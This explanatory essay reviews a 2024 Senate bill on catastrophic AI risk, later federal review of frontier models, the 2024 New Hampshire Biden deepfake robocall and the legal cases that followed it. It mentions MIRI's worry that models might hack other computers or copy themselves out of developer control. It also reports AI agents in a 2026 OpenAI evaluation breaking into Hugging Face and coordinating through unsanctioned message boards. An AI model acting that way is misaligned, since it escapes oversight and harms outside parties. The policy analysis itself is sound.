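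Romney had expected slow progress, saying in June 2024 that Congress moves "as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. Schumer's group had published its own plan for AI legislation the month before. That plan and its supporting material mentioned existential risks once.

### Supporters and critics

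The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for rules against catastrophic AI risks, welcomed the bill the day after its introduction. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said it would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He cited the review deadline and the presumption of approval but gave no estimate of the cost. The group knew the bill had come too late to pass and hoped the next Congress would use it as a blueprint.

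MIRI had called the framework "an excellent first step" but thought it left out half of the problem. All four risks it covered involved people misusing a model. MIRI was also worried about models that act in ways their makers never intended, even when the user is careful and means well. A model might attack another computer to get resources or information, or copy itself out of its developer's control. Because this danger comes from the model itself, MIRI wrote, it can arise during training or internal testing, so evaluations should start well before release.

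MIRI also wanted outside audits, because it did not think AI companies should be "grading their own homework". Under the bill, however, the developer would run the test, while the office would write it and check the results. The under secretary could ask for more material, which offered some protection against a misleading report but not against a developer failing to find a dangerous ability.

IBM opposed licensing altogether. Chris Padilla, its head of government affairs, told reporters in 2024 that the government should hold developers and users liable in court for the harm they cause. He also defended open-source AI, which he compared to the open-source operating system Linux, arguing that many outside developers will find more dangers in a system than one company examining its own product.

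The open-source argument works better for flaws than for misuse. Outsiders can find a bug in Linux and send everyone a fix. But as MIRI pointed out, anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo its safety training. Finding that weakness does not fix the copies people already have. Liability is limited because no company could pay for a pandemic, but it applies to any model, however much computation went into it.

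A more political objection is that control over releases gives officials power over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in writing about White House vetting of AI models that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. These might serve the public at first, but officials could later use the same power to restrict speech. The senators' bill limited the grounds for a prohibition to five kinds of risk and set deadlines. Its appeal process offered weaker protection because appeals went to the under secretary's boss.

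### The threshold in 2026

If Congress had passed the bill in December 2024, its main rules would have been due a year later. By the end of 2026, its threshold would have excluded many of the models it was meant to cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

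According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. It can therefore be fairly compared with the bill's measure, which was total computation. According to a reply to the post, Anthropic's most powerful lines, Mythos and Fable, might still have used more. The bill might therefore have covered the strongest models but missed others that were nearly as powerful.

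MIRI had anticipated that a fixed threshold would become outdated. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 in December 2026, after four halvings. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to lower the threshold quickly, but under the bill, the secretary of commerce could only recommend changes to Congress, at least once every two years.

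The bill's safety test would also have weakened over time. Its baseline was what someone could do without a covered model, which included using a powerful model just below the threshold. As those models improved, the baseline would rise, and a covered model would seem to add less danger.

AI companies have begun to discuss a different measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the result of training, so it reflects gains from better methods that a count of operations misses. But it does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers teach it to write code and solve problems.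 Kaplan saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, exposing a different gap. Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents coordinated the attack through unsanctioned message boards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

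This happened without anyone releasing a model. Review under the bill began only when a developer was about to "deploy" a model, which the bill defined as providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The bill also covered only models that users in the United States could access, so it was unclear whether an unreleased model counted.

Some other parts of the bill might have helped. The office could have set standards for reducing cyber risks during a model's development, and a forceful under secretary might have used them to require secure test environments. But the bill's security rules mainly aimed to prevent theft of a model's weights, and they included no explicit duty to keep a model from attacking others.

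This is awkward for any system that relies on tests, because a developer has to let a model try hacking to find out whether it is good at it. The bill would have required more such evaluations without saying how to contain them. MIRI's advice to plan for risks during internal testing fits the incident well. Alstott's assessments during training would have given outsiders an earlier look at the model, but he designed them to judge national security threats and did not specifically propose checks on test environments.

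IBM's preferred remedy does cover this kind of case. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A lawsuit comes after the damage, but it does not depend on a computing threshold or on whether the company released anything.

### Federal review of frontier models now

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, such as operators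 of critical infrastructure.

The order avoids the problem with the 10^26 threshold because it tests abilities instead of counting operations. In other ways it is narrower than the senators' bill, since it does not cover biological or chemical weapons and expressly rules out a mandatory licence. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, the same as the bill, while some in industry wanted 14.

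The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. But the government has not always let developers choose. Within weeks of the order, the administration made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 model because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of vetted organizations, under pressure from the administration. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default".

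These cases support the James Madison Institute's warning about official power, but they also weaken the argument that companies are freer without a law. The senators' bill would have required reasons, a deadline and a chance to appeal. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the Atlantic Council, argued that developers now risk losing a flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. The Council wanted Congress to legislate because a later president can easily undo executive measures.

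The administration finished its voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the largest companies had been able to read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out. The senators had wanted to avoid rules that kept out new competitors.

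The NSA helps write the classified test and also decides which models meet its threshold, so no outsider can catch a mistake. To fix this, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centers run the tests, with the NSA keeping the final decision. The centers already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for money.

None of this gives the government a clear view of what happens inside a company before it plans a release. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. House members introduced two bills that July. One would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The other, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest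 developers to report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also require independent audits, which the senators had left out of their 2024 bill.

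## Deepfakes, the 2024 New Hampshire robocall and Hassan's response

The senators' 2024 bill dealt with weapons and did not cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio, images or video made with AI. Allen had warned about them at the September hearing. Four months later, a political consultant used one in a robocall to voters in New Hampshire, Hassan's state. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the state attorney general and the courts handled nearly all of the response. Hassan did little about the robocall, and her inquiries into voice cloning came two years later.

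### Allen's proposal for detectable fakes

Allen told the senators that an amateur with a laptop could make forgeries that would once have cost Hollywood hundreds of millions of dollars. His office at the Pentagon had worked with DARPA, the military's research agency, on detecting forgeries. He said that forgeries were getting better and cheaper faster than anyone's ability to detect them was improving.

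The political deepfakes Allen had seen were clumsy, including a Russian one in which Ukraine's president appeared to surrender. This gave him almost no comfort, because he expected both the tools and the people using them to improve. He recalled that the course of an attempted coup in Turkey changed when the president appeared on live television by video call and asked people to go into the streets. A convincing fake at such a moment could have a similar effect.

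In the record published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Allen suggested requiring the makers of deepfake software to leave a flaw in its output that a computer could find. He knew how to download such software but not how to write it, and he thought the law could make use of that difference. His example was the pulse. Each heartbeat sends blood into the face and changes its color too slightly for people to notice, but software can measure the change in a video. If the law barred deepfake programs from reproducing this change, a fake could still look perfect in a film, but a computer would detect it.

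Romney objected that within a few years China, Russia and Iran would have their own software, and the United States could not stop them from "putting a flush on the face". Allen agreed and said foreign intelligence services would require stronger measures. He meant his rule for people like amateur cybercriminals and thought it would place practically no burden on filmmakers and researchers.

Neither of them discussed the possibility that a skilled programmer could remove the flaw from a deepfake tool and share the altered version with amateurs. Allen's own example was open-source, so it could be altered this way, much as people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded AI model.

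### The robocall

On Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November. It also warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump.

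According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's. On Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, and sent back two versions just over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

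Kramer then gave the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that makes automated calls. He told it to spoof the caller ID by displaying a number he had found in campaign finance records. The number belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group asking people to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, about an hour after the calls began, Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 of them.

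Confused voters called the number back. The number's owner left dinner at a restaurant to deal with the calls, spent the next two days correcting the message, and reported it to the attorney general's office on Monday morning. The office announced that day that the voice appeared to be artificial (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit*, 2024).

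Kramer had wrongly told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen but leaves the phone companies' records intact. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for a number of the New Hampshire robocalls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership. The FCC cited Life's reply to a subpoena, dated 7 February, as the evidence connecting the calls to Kramer. The public learned his name on 23 February, when the magician spoke to NBC News, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

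### Whether Allen's rule would have helped

Kramer and the magician resembled the amateurs Allen had in mind. They depended on a commercial website, whose owner would have been easier to regulate than a foreign intelligence service.

However, a hidden flaw helps only if someone checks for it. A phone call has no face to examine, so audio would need a different mark, one that survived the poor sound quality of a phone line. The people who answered could not analyze the recording, and the calls were over in about an hour. Even without a mark, officials suspected by the next day that the recording was fake. Pindrop, a voice-security company, later concluded from the recording that ElevenLabs' software had produced it. Allen's rule might have made that analysis quicker and more certain, but it would not have stopped the calls unless a company had scanned the recording before dialing.

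In a later lawsuit, Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to a check at that point. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) requires an employee to listen to every recorded message before a calling campaign begins. Clients must sign a statement for each caller ID number they use. If the review finds spoofed numbers or threats to voters, the companies must drop the client and alert the authorities. An employee might well question a message in the president's voice if the consultant who ordered it had no connection to him. The employee would have little reason to suspect a less famous voice, and a machine-readable mark would be more useful in that case.

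### The FCC's ruling and fines

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that voices made with AI count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using one in a robocall. Because the FCC was interpreting an existing law, it did not need Congress to pass a new one.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September under a different law, which bans false caller ID information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm. The commission charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was serious. The cloned voice helped show that Kramer meant to deceive people, but the violation was displaying a false number.

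Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to stricter know-your-customer rules. Kramer refused to pay his fine. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about phone companies that an FCC fine does not by itself create an enforceable debt. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the Justice Department must first sue and win at a trial where the court does not have to defer to the FCC's findings. Kramer can ignore the fine unless the department takes him to court.

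The consent rule also came under pressure in August 2026, when the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers reach cellphones without consent, including with AI voices. Its president wanted political speech treated like calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments. Rouzer objected on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), arguing that the change could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices. The FCC took public comments, but a spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). The rule was still in force in the last week before the November elections.

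### An acquittal and a civil judgment

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025 he admitted arranging the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about unregulated AI. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that he called them "my one good deed this year".

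Kramer's behavior at the time fits poorly with his account that he was trying to warn the public. The day after the calls, he texted the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh". The magician said Kramer had also asked him to delete their emails. Someone trying to warn the public would have had reason to come forward sooner, though Kramer could point out that the FCC acted within three weeks.

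Kramer's lawyers relied heavily on the primary's unusual status, calling the vote a meaningless straw poll to which the voter suppression law did not apply. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar at Biden's request and had not approved the January vote. The lawyers also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary and the message never gave Biden's name.

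The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Jurors may have accepted these arguments, but a not guilty verdict doesn't include reasons, and it doesn't establish that such calls are legal. The same defense would be harder to make in an ordinary election with the imitated candidate on the ballot.

The League of Women Voters and three voters had also sued Kramer in federal court. He never appeared, so the court treated their factual claims as true and did not hold a trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable under federal and state law and set damages at $7,500 for each voter. It also proposed permanently barring him nationwide from using false caller ID in election calls or faking someone's voice in automated ones without that person's consent. His acquittal did not prevent this because the civil claims involved different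 laws and a lower standard of proof. Judge McAuliffe approved the recommendation on 20 November (*Order*, 2025). Kramer said he would not pay the voters either, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

All three voters had recognized the call as fake and voted anyway. Fortune (2024) reported that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate and that Kramer cited the margin as evidence that he had not suppressed turnout. The case shows how cheaply someone could attempt this kind of deception, but how well it worked is unclear because a wide margin can't show how many people stayed home.

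### Hassan's part in 2024

Hassan's only recorded response to the robocall appears to be her signature on a letter of 15 February 2024, published in the Office of Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Leads NH Delegation in Urging Further Coordination to Prevent AI Robocalls* (2024). Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat in the House, led the letter, and the state's other three members of Congress signed it. The four thanked the FCC for its work, praised its ruling on AI voices, and asked it to consider working with the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. They offered to find the FCC more money if it needed any, but did not propose a new law.

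Other senators went further. In a letter, Jeanne Shaheen, New Hampshire's senior senator, asked the Justice Department to report any gaps in the law that kept federal agencies from punishing such deepfakes. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Susan Collins of Maine had introduced a bill in September 2023 to ban materially deceptive AI-made audio and video of federal candidates. CBS News reported that the bill would have applied to a call like Kramer's, but the Senate had not passed it.

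Hassan's subcommittee had jurisdiction over disinformation, but none of its three remaining hearings was about deepfakes or elections. A Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on 16 April 2024, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024). New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, testified at the hearing.

### Voice cloning and scams since 2025

Hassan became more active on deepfakes after the subcommittee ended, and her main concern was fraud. In 2025, as the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, she began investigating what companies and federal agencies were doing about scams, according to Marketplace's *Sen. Maggie Hassan on financial scams* (2026).

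On 16 April 2026, Hassan wrote to four voice-cloning companies, including ElevenLabs, asking how they kept scammers from abusing their products. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) describes several New Hampshire cases. A New York man went to prison for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three families in the state by convincing them that relatives were in trouble. Victims said the callers used AI to imitate a relative's voice, and one remembered hearing "my son's voice full of terror". Police in Merrimack County investigated dozens of reports of similar calls in 2024.

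Hassan also cited an FBI figure of $893 million in reported losses in 2025 from scams involving AI of any kind, so the figure does not show how much people lost to cloned voices. She also cited a March 2025 Consumer Reports finding that most of the leading voice-cloning products had no technical means of stopping people from copying a voice without permission.

A consent check of that kind would work earlier than Allen's hidden flaw and might prevent a fake recording from being made. That matters because a parent who hears a child begging for bail money will not stop to analyze the audio. The check might also have kept the magician from producing Biden's voice on a commercial site. It would do less about open-source software, which people can run on their own computers without asking any company.

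In July 2026 Hassan turned to Hugging Face, where people share AI models. She pressed the company to stop users from making sexual deepfakes of women and children without consent, citing research by the watchdog AI Forensics, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses AI Model Platform on Need to Combat Nonconsensual Deepfakes*. As a senator in the minority, she could not on her own force the companies to meet her requests for information and action.
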